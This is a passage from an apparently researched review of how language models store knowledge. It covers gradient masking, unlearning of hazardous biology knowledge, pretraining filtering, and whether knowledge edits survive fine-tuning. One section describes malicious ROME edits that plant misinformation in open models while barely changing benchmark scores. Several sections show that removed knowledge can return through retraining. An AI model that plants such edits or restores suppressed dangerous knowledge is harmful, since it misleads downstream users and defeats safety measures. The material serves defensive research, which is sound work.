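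The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main experiments with a small adjustment to the output probabilities, but not when they measured leakage. Spanish is also an easy test case, since much of its vocabulary is distinctive. They did not measure leakage for biology, which shares most of its vocabulary with other subjects.

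### Why unlabeled text follows the labels

Leakage is low even though no mask applies to unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation they call absorption. In their account, the labeled examples first build useful features in the designated weights. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabeled text, which reduces the error that would otherwise train the other weights to do the same thing.

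A model with two parallel parts shows how this could work. Its output is y = a2 · a1 · x + b2 · b1 · x, where the a weights are designated and the b weights are ordinary. Training on labeled biology text has already raised both a weights to 1, while both b weights are still at 0.1, so the output for x = 1 is 1.01. The model then trains on an unlabeled biology text for which the output should be 1.2.

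The error is −0.19. As in the earlier two-weight model, each weight's gradient is the error times its partner, so it is −0.19 for the a weights and −0.019 for the b weights. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes the a weights to 1.019 and the b weights to 0.1019. This raises the designated part's contribution to the output by 0.0384 and the ordinary part's by 0.0004, so about 99% of the increase in output comes from the designated weights, even without a mask. If the a weights had been missing, the error would have been −1.19, and the b weights would have moved about six times as far.

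Shilov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the bilingual model. They switched off all the masks and measured the size of the gradients from each text relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the designated weights than in the ordinary ones, and English text did the reverse. The designated weights got much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, but the ordinary weights got gradients of nearly the same size from both. They concluded that the direction of the updates, which they did not measure, must matter too. They took these measurements in a finished model with perfect labels, so they didn't observe absorption as it happened.

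A comparison by Cloud and colleagues supports the idea that the designated neurons must take part in processing unlabeled text. They trained models with 28 million weights to forget stories that mention trees or forests. When they labeled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of what the model had learned about them than filtering did, though the model got worse at other stories. They also tried DEMix, which has a separate MLP for each kind of story and runs only one at a time. Unlabeled forest stories ran through the MLP for ordinary stories, so deleting the other MLP helped the model forget forest stories only when every one had a label.

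With absorption, the data and the training method together determine where knowledge is stored. The training procedure treats all unlabeled text alike, yet Spanish and English stories mainly update different weights, so the data has an effect. But the Spanish stories update those particular weights because masks on earlier Spanish text had prepared them. If the developer had chosen a different attention head and different neurons, the same stories would presumably have updated those instead.

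In ordinary fine-tuning, pretraining could have an effect similar to that of the masks, so that new facts tend to end up in weights that already help to predict similar text. Chen and colleagues found that models learned facts without much change in which MLPs they relied on. This would fit that explanation, but none of the masking experiments tested it.

### Separate modules for dangerous subjects

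*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on knowledge so far. Its method, GRAM, adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject runs through both the main MLP and the extra one. Training on this text always updates the extra MLP, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. A developer can then switch each subject on or off separately.

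The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. This one model performed about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, on both the subjects it was supposed to keep and those it was supposed to lose. The result held roughly from 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once, and at 5 billion weights GRAM's score on the subject it kept did not fit the trend.

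A simpler way to force knowledge into chosen weights did equally well when every text had a label. The researchers trained a model only on general text, froze it, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject.

When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering or LoRA did. Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training compute that would give the same loss. In a model with 400 million weights, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two. A ratio of 0.60 is far from zero, but part of it comes from general English, which helps a model predict a virology paper even if it knows no virology. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly. Their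 experiments with larger models all had complete labels, so they don't show how well absorption works at 5 billion weights.

Two smaller experiments tested what controls where knowledge is stored. In models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's procedure, and trained GRAM's extra MLPs with the procedure they had used for the adapters. The module's shape made little difference, and the training procedure mattered more. In a model trained on children's stories, they varied how often text on special topics could update the shared weights. When it always could, rather than never, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model kept, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics it was supposed to lose. Keeping knowledge in one place therefore gives up some of the benefit of sharing it.

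*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It localized cheating on tasks rather than knowledge of facts.

### When the other weights come to depend on them

Even if training stores knowledge in chosen weights, deleting those weights may not be safe. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. They masked gradients so that the repeated stories updated only memorization neurons and the other stories updated only general neurons.

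This went wrong in two ways. Even with all its neurons in place, the model was worse at predicting new stories than an ordinarily trained one, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage was greater the longer the model had trained. Those neurons had been active on every story, so the general neurons had adapted to their presence. If the right output is 10 and the memorization neurons add 3, the general neurons learn to add 7, so the output after deletion is 7 instead of 10. SGTM reduces this problem by running the model without the designated weights on some of the ordinary text.

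Ghosal and colleagues' own solution lets every text update the general neurons. They reserved 30% of the neurons as "memorization sinks" and gave each story an identifier that always switched on the same subset of them. The general neurons can also memorize a story, but training on other stories partly erases it from them. The story's own sinks retain it because they are switched off for most other stories. Over many repetitions, the memorized text should build up in the sinks.

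After the researchers removed all the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of what it would have been without memorization. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Much of the memorized text was evidently still in the shared weights. The method also needs consistent identifiers. It still worked with random errors in 10% of the identifiers, but it worked much less well with errors in half of them.

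The same study has some evidence on how data affects location without masking. At least with one localization method, the researchers could remove random strings of tokens by deleting neurons, with little damage to the model. Deleting neurons to remove natural stories either removed less of the text or did more damage. Random strings have little in common with other text, so training may not store them in weights that the model uses for ordinary language.

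### Personal details in random weights

The weights in these experiments form whole neurons, heads or modules, but LACUNA shows that they don't have to. Boglioni and colleagues built it to test unlearning methods on models where they already knew which weights held the facts. They invented 1,200 people, with details such as birth cities, email addresses and driver's license numbers, and divided them into six groups. Each group got a random 5% of the weights, scattered over all but the last two layers, and no weight belonged to more than one group.

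They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The data consisted of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could update all weights. Finally, they trained the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 people whom they left out of the later tests.

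Both models memorized enough personal details for the tests, and the larger one memorized more. They revealed clearly fewer of these details than copies trained on the same data without masks. The masked and unmasked versions both scored close to the original models on four standard benchmarks of general ability. The one exception was a difference of about 4% for the larger model on an easy science test, and the difference went the other way on the harder version.

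Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks of whole neurons and attention heads. They found no significant difference in how much the models memorized, so storing a fact doesn't seem to require weights that form a natural unit.

The number of weights mattered much more. Masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights failed in both models, even though 1% of the larger model is up to 70 million weights and the data described only about 200 people. A simple shortage of space is unlikely to explain the failures, because Pletenev and colleagues' LoRA adapters learned nearly 3,000 facts with 1.8 million trainable numbers. LoRA can use those few numbers to adjust whole matrices in a coordinated way, whereas training through a sparse mask cannot change most of each matrix. In LACUNA, ordinary text also kept changing the weights that were supposed to hold the personal details.

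### Chosen locations and natural ones

LACUNA's random masks are strong evidence that a model can store facts in places no one would have predicted, but they provide little evidence of where it would have stored them otherwise. The same is true of successful edits with ROME. To find where a model naturally stores a fact, researchers still have to study models trained without masks.

SGTM, GRAM and memorization sinks all reserve part of every layer, and LACUNA's masks cover nearly all layers. These experiments therefore test the choice of weights within layers, but not whether a fact would work equally well in early and late layers. Feng and colleagues' frozen-layer experiments suggest that it would not. LACUNA's questions also ask for only one detail at a time, so they can't show whether the model can reason with what it stored.

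The main practical obstacle for developers is that labels have to exist before training. SGTM and GRAM can work with missing labels, but someone still has to decide in advance which subjects are dangerous and find many examples. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Some knowledge is useful for both harmful and harmless purposes, and Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate it cleanly. They also don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation created in pretraining.

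## Does the location of dangerous knowledge decide how well it can be removed?

Developers trained most existing models without gradient masking, so they can remove dangerous knowledge from them only by changing weights whose contents nobody knows. Researchers disagree about how much it would help to first find the weights that hold the knowledge. In the best-controlled test, unlearning worked about as well in randomly chosen weights as in the ones that held the facts. Other experiments suggest that removal lasts longer when it changes the weights that hold the knowledge. The most durable results so far come from models that learned little of the dangerous material to begin with.

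### RMU changes a few chosen layers

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

The developer picks one layer and a random direction, u. On text from the forget set, training pushes that layer's activations toward a fixed point along u. On text from the retain set, it keeps them close to their values in the original model:

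loss = ‖a(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖a(retain text) − a₀(retain text)‖²

Here a is the activation in the model during unlearning and a₀ is the activation in the original model. c determines how far the target point lies from the origin, and α determines how strongly the method protects the retain set. In the version that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, u has length 1 and no negative entries.

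Suppose activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A text about viruses gives (3, 12), which adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss. A text about cooking gave (2, 1) in the original model and now gives (2.1, 1), which adds 0.01α, or 1 if α is 100. Every text in the forget set has the same target, so if training succeeds, questions about two different viruses produce almost the same activations at this layer, and the later layers receive little information that distinguishes them.

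RMU computes its loss at a single layer but updates only the MLPs of that layer and the two before it, as Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) explain in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. If the target is layer 7, RMU changes the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7. If the MLP in layer 20 stores a fact about viruses, RMU leaves the fact there, though the model may no longer be able to retrieve it from the scrambled activations.

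Developers choose the layers for RMU by trial and error. *KUDA* proposes choosing them by causal tracing instead, and its method removed nearly all the targeted knowledge on WMDP while reducing general ability by 1.7%. But the method also uses a different loss and filters out updates that would disturb retained knowledge, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the tracing helped. Hase and colleagues' experiments on editing give some reason to doubt that it helped much.

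### SimNPO can change any weight

SimNPO makes the answers in the forget set less probable and leaves gradient descent to find the weights that achieve this. Boglioni and colleagues give its loss for one answer:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log P(answer) − δ)

The answer has n tokens, β and δ are settings, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Dividing by n makes long and short answers count equally.

Plain gradient ascent keeps pushing after a model has forgotten an answer, which can ruin the model. SimNPO eases off. With δ at zero, it multiplies the gradient of the answer's average log probability by

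w = 2q / (1 + q), where q = P(answer)^(β/n)

Boglioni and colleagues set β to 10. If each token of an answer has a probability of 0.9, then q is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and w is 0.52. When the probability per token falls to 0.5, q is about 0.001 and w is 0.002, so the push is more than 200 times weaker.

The full SimNPO method adds ordinary training on the retain set. Neither part of the loss specifies a layer, so training can reduce the loss by erasing a fact, blocking its retrieval or adding something that outweighs it.

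### Erased, or no longer retrieved?

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They started from the view of an MLP as a lookup table, in which the values of g(x · W_in), which they call coefficients, select among facts stored in the rows of W_out.

They made Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using text from the models' pretraining data or a replica of it. One method was DPO. The other was Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They then put parts of the original model back, five neighboring layers at a time, and measured how far the output returned to normal:

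recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's output scores, so 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| W_out | Below 0.001, whichever layers they chose |
| Attention outputs in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
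| Attention outputs and MLP coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the facts in place and changed how the model retrieved them, mainly through the coefficients in the last layers. Their evidence about the last layers is weaker because copying those coefficients from the original model, like other activation patching, also brings in the effects of its earlier layers. Recovering the facts this way therefore doesn't show that unlearning changed the last layers' weights.

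Restoring W_out is a better test because it moves weights instead of activations, but it could still miss small changes spread over more than five layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model stores new facts well only when both halves of its MLPs can change, so a change to W_in might count as partial erasure. The experiment didn't include RMU or SimNPO.

Later work supports the general view. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified hundreds of vectors that encode particular concepts within the weights of two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but deleting them directly removed the knowledge.

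In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) studied facts learned in fine-tuning. They translated TOFU into four more languages, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on it, and then made the models forget 1% of its fictional authors, mostly by training them to answer that they didn't know. Unlearning changed activations in the later layers but left those in the early and middle layers much the same. The researchers could recover about 50% of the removed knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, so the weights must still have held a lot of it.

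The language used for unlearning also mattered. When Qwen had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English cut its score on English questions from 93 to about 3, while unlearning them in German cut that score by only 17 points. This difference is hard to explain if unlearning erased knowledge shared across languages, but the evidence is weaker because Qwen could answer few of the German questions even before unlearning.

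A model can be taught to answer "I don't know" by changing only its last few layers, so changes to late layers are unsurprising with this kind of training. RMU changes earlier layers because the developer chooses them. So which layers unlearning changes depends partly on the method, as it does for editing.

### Aiming at the weights that hold the facts

If these methods miss the stored facts, targeting the weights that hold them might work better. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* using TOFU, with 10% of the facts as the forget set.

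They first used three localization methods to choose 10% of the rows of W_out across the model, and updated only those rows during unlearning. For comparison, they updated a random 10%. A model usually loses more of its other knowledge as it unlearns more, so they plotted what the model kept against what it forgot and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. In Llama 3.1 8B, the area was 0.529 for the random rows and 0.525 for the best localization method. In OLMo 2 7B, the areas were 0.582 and 0.542, respectively.

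The localization methods may simply have picked the wrong rows. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided the location themselves:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set only.
2. They chose a random 10% of the rows of W_out and trained only those on the forget set, so the new facts had to go there.
3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either those rows or a different random 10%.

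| Unlearning method | Llama, true location | Llama, other rows | OLMo, true location | OLMo, other rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. None of the differences was close to statistically significant, and a second measure of the trade-off gave the same result. Lee and colleagues also tried training each layer's MLP to reproduce the outputs it produced before the model saw the forget set. Updating the other rows restored those outputs about as well as updating the true ones.

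This is strong evidence that a model can stop producing a fact without any change to the weights that store it. Other weights can cancel the original weights' contribution, as with edits that override a fact, and later training might then bring the fact back. Lee and colleagues measured only forgetting and retention, so their experiment couldn't distinguish canceling a fact from erasing it.

Two features of the design also made location less likely to matter. A tenth of the rows of W_out in Llama 3.1 8B contains about 188 million weights, far more than it should take to counteract 400 questions and answers. Both sets of rows also came from layers throughout the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether choosing the right depth helps.

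### Where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared different stages of recall and measured how durable the edits were. They distinguished MLPs that look up a fact while the model reads a name from later components that turn the fact into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected these methods to score the later components higher. Editing those components could leave the fact in the residual stream, where another kind of question could still elicit it.

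They tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays, using Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to make the models name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing.

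To test how well the edits lasted, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The model recovered about 20% of the forgotten sports after edits to the lookup MLPs and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits to any other set of weights.

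Probes gave a similar result. After edits guided by tracing, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers almost every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers, and changing those layers was bound to affect what a probe could recover there.

The durability result also comes from a single task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, retraining the model on half of the players revealed the answer for the rest. With facts from CounterFact, the models relearned almost nothing, whichever weights had changed. The one informative test covered only three sports, and its edits replaced facts instead of removing them. It is good evidence that lookup MLPs were a better target than the components causal tracing picked, but it doesn't show that editing them can remove a body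 of dangerous knowledge.

This doesn't contradict the results of Lee and colleagues, who compared one scattered set of MLP weights with another and didn't retrain their models afterward. Suppressing a fact at an early stage could be harder to reverse even if many weights can suppress it.

### Telling the method where to look

In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues confined the personal details of invented people to randomly chosen weights, so they knew where the details were stored. They then made their models forget the details of some of these people, checked whether the weights that changed were the ones that held those details, and tested whether the removal lasted.

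Boglioni and colleagues' precision score is the chance that a random weight from the right set shows more sign of change than a random weight from outside it. If two weights in the set moved by 5 and 2, and two outside it moved by 3 and 1, the weight from the set moved more in three of the four possible pairs, which gives 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5. They measured change in several ways and reported each method's best score.

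The results below are for email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model. The last column shows the share of tokens in the removed addresses that the model still got right.

| Method | How it chooses weights | Precision | Tokens still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Edits MLPs in early and middle layers | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | Uses gradients to choose parts of the model | 0.500 | 36.8% |
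| SimNPO | Leaves the choice to training | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | Receives the true location | 0.915 | 1.6% |

AlphaEdit is a knowledge-editing method based on ROME and MEMIT. OracleGrad is Gradient Difference with updates restricted to the right weights, so its high precision follows from its design. The important result is that this simple method removed the addresses almost completely while the model kept the details it was meant to keep.

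SimNPO removed other kinds of detail about as well as OracleGrad. After SimNPO, the smaller model still got 1.7% of phone number tokens right, compared with 6.3% after OracleGrad. SimNPO's main weakness was the damage it did to other knowledge. In the model with 7 billion weights, it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5.

Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models further on other people's details and counted how many of 100 removed email addresses came back. OracleGrad leaked the fewest, SimNPO leaked more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, despite changing mostly the wrong weights. In the larger model, even MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak the same people's details, so some facts may be hard to remove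 by any method.

The comparison lacks the control that made Lee and colleagues' experiment informative. OracleGrad is given the location, but it also uses a different loss from SimNPO and can change fewer weights. Running Gradient Difference on an equally large random set of weights would show how much the location contributes. Without that test, LACUNA is suggestive evidence that precision makes removal more durable, and the results for numbers count against a simple link between the two.

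### Are planted facts representative?

Real dangerous knowledge would probably be harder to remove precisely than LACUNA's email addresses. LACUNA put the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights, but a model that learned virology from textbooks may use many of the same weights for both vaccines and pathogens. Boglioni and colleagues also added the details late in training, and facts from fine-tuning are generally easier to remove than facts from pretraining. They acknowledge that a model may not store memories in well-defined places, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

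OracleGrad's results are therefore best read as what unlearning could achieve if knowledge were neatly separated and someone knew exactly where it was. The other methods' low scores are harder to dismiss, because the knowledge in LACUNA did have a definite location. The test is still severe, since AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole components, and no component matches a random scatter of single weights. But Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the components those methods edited, and it was no better.

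### How separate the knowledge is

Wherever dangerous knowledge is stored, it may be hard to remove because it shares so much of the model with harmless knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods such as RMU for disturbing all the features of an activation equally when different kinds of knowledge overlap in them.

Wybitul and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap in September 2026. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They didn't delete the designated weights. They wanted biology to be more separate from other subjects in some models than in others. By three measures, the final layer's activations for biology and for other text were further apart in models trained with more masking.

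They then applied three unlearning methods to all six models, without telling the methods anything about the masks. To compare the models fairly, they looked at the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

| Unlearning method | Damage in the model without masking, relative to the most separated models |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much |
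| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much |

Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. Its results had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them may not be real. With RMU, the damage was very small in every model, and the model with only 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models.

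The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so something about the models themselves made unlearning less damaging. The separation may be the cause, but masking also moves biology into designated weights and may change the model in other ways. Those weights were spread over all 16 layers, and RMU changed the MLPs in only three, so it couldn't change most of them. Masking still helped RMU, which favors separation over precise targeting as the explanation.

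This also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that facts are harder to remove selectively when a model learned them from the same paragraphs as facts it should keep. But Wybitul and colleagues measured only collateral damage, so greater separation might not make removal more durable.

### How much retraining it takes to bring knowledge back

Shilov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of how durable the removal is in their Wikipedia experiment, which used SGTM to remove biology. They retrained each finished model on a mix of biology and other text and counted how many biology tokens it needed to match an ordinary model's loss on the subject.

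| How the model lost biology | Biology tokens needed to return to baseline |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter (leaves out biology articles) | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter (also leaves out related subjects) | 92 million |

SGTM withstood retraining for seven times as long as RMU, but so did the strict filter, which involves no localization. With both SGTM and filtering, the weights left in the finished model had stored little knowledge of biology during training. RMU changed a few MLPs in a model that already contained that knowledge, and a short period of retraining undid the effect.

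Some of SGTM's durability could have come from its model being slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues checked this by retraining filtered models from earlier checkpoints, when their general knowledge was no better than that of SGTM's model. In this comparison, SGTM lasted about as long as the weak filter. Early in retraining, its loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of its model's biology knowledge only superficially.

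SGTM's deletion may also be durable mostly because the knowledge never formed, since this version had learned so little biology beforehand. The looser version would better test whether deletion is durable. All these models were also small, and loss on Wikipedia articles only roughly indicates whether a model can do anything dangerous.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering in much larger models, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. The filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the remaining documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

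The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

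These models remained resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within several hundred steps. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains LoRA adapters in several layers to redirect a model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same training didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

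The 300 million tokens aren't directly comparable with the 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, because one test measured a large model's answers to specialist questions and the other measured a small model's loss on encyclopedia articles. But both results suggest that teaching a model knowledge it never acquired takes far more training than restoring knowledge that was suppressed.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. Choosing which weights store the knowledge cannot fix this weakness, and SGTM would probably share it, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using such passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

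O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This helped little and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What developers do

By 2025, several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues described the practice as increasingly common, citing OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Several of these researchers work at Anthropic, but they present SGTM as a proof of concept, not as a method in use.

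Durable removal matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them and the developer can't take them back. A developer that keeps the weights private can also monitor requests and block dangerous answers, and it may want to keep the knowledge for some customers, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a separate database. The best practical reason to localize dangerous knowledge is that one training run with SGTM can produce both a full model for those users and a reduced model for everyone else. A developer who wants only the reduced model can filter the data instead, provided the labels are good enough to catch most of the dangerous material.

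## Do edits survive later training, and does their location matter?

Knowledge edits often fail when someone trains the edited model further, even on text unrelated to the edited facts. Edits last longer when later training doesn't change the layer they are in, so location matters. But an edit can fail even if later training changes none of the weights it modified.

Developers rarely use a model exactly as it was released. If a company corrects an error in a model and its customers then fine-tune it, the correction should last, or someone will have to repeat it for every new version. But anyone with a model's weights can plant false information in it and publish the result, and people who build on that model would want fine-tuning to remove the edit. Such edits are hard to notice. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), ROME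 edits that planted misinformation in Llama 3 8B changed its scores on four general tests by at most 1.3 points, although a small classifier could detect edits made with ROME and MEMIT. Removing every edit could also remove useful corrections, as *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) points out.

### Edited facts and pretrained facts

The earlier findings about edited facts in GPT-2 XL come from *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025). Wen and Zhang replaced 50 facts that were well established in the model with false ones, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They made these edits using ROME, MEMIT (ten facts at a time), single-layer fine-tuning, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change.

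They then trained the edited models on web text, factual statements, movie reviews or instructions with answers. To keep this training from contradicting or reinforcing the tested facts, they removed any text that shared keywords with those facts. They also stopped each run at a fixed level of performance so that all the edited models learned roughly the same amount.

Every edit worked at first, but many failed after the further training. For comparison, Wen and Zhang tracked 100 pretrained facts that they had not edited. The model got about 80% of these right after an edit and still about 80% after the further training. Llama 3 8B gave similar results after training on instructions:

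| Editing method | Edited layers (of 32) | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6 | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 1 | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 27 to 32 | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits seem to have survived further training as well as pretrained facts did, but the edited facts started at 100% before falling, while the pretrained facts had already dropped to about 80% when that training began.

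An edit could be lost in later training even when the edited model gave it a high probability. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a 25.8% probability as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME raised the probability of a false answer, "Apple", to 99.2%. After less than half a pass through the web text, "Apple" fell to 29.7%, and after two passes the three most probable answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. The further training removed the false answer without restoring the true one, so fine-tuning is at best a partial remedy for malicious edits.

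The training data also affected which edits survived. After training on web text, reviews or instructions, ROME and MEMIT edits survived less well than those made by other methods. But when the training data were factual statements in the same format as the edits, ROME's edits survived best. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the format of its prompt, which would make the edit vulnerable to training in other formats.

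MALMEN's results don't fit well with the idea that edits fail because training overwrites them. MALMEN edited the last layers, where Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes weights most, yet its edits lasted well in three of the four kinds of training. However, the editing methods differ in much more than location, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location.

### Freezing the edited layer

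Wen and Zhang tested location more directly by limiting which layers of GPT-2 XL the further training could change. They used only ROME and single-layer fine-tuning for this test, because each puts its whole edit in one layer.

In one test, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and then trained a window of five layers. Edits survived better when the window was farther from layer 10, but its position made little difference to how well pretrained facts survived. They explain that an edit is concentrated in one layer, while pretraining spreads a fact over several.

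In the other test, they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. The later the cutoff, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, out of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. Training fewer layers took more passes through the data to reach the same performance, so shorter training doesn't explain why the edits survived.

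This second test is also evidence that overwriting doesn't fully explain why edits fail. The edited weights in layer 1 stayed frozen whichever cutoff Wen and Zhang used, yet more edits failed when training could change the layers after layer 10 than when it could change only those after layer 40. If the token vectors also stayed frozen, the edited weights received the same inputs in every run, so the extra failures must have come from changes in how later layers used the edited information.

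Both tests edited one fact at a time in an older model with 48 fairly small layers. Freezing the edited layer is also harder with many edits, which Wen and Zhang acknowledge could eventually occupy every layer.

### How much the model matters

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested far more settings, 254 in all, in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* They varied the model, the editing method and the number of edits (up to 10,000). They then trained the edited models with full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. The training data was either commonsense questions or HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

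They measured loss relative to each model's success before the further training:

loss = (success before − success after) / success before

Losses here are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. With facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the average loss was 38.1% after full fine-tuning, 28.7% after LoRA and 29.9% after DoRA. But the loss after full fine-tuning varied widely by model. It was 4.5% for GPT-J, 35.4% for GPT-2 XL and 74.4% for Llama 2 7B.

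The success rates reported for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits also allow a comparison of MEMIT with AlphaEdit. These are the average losses:

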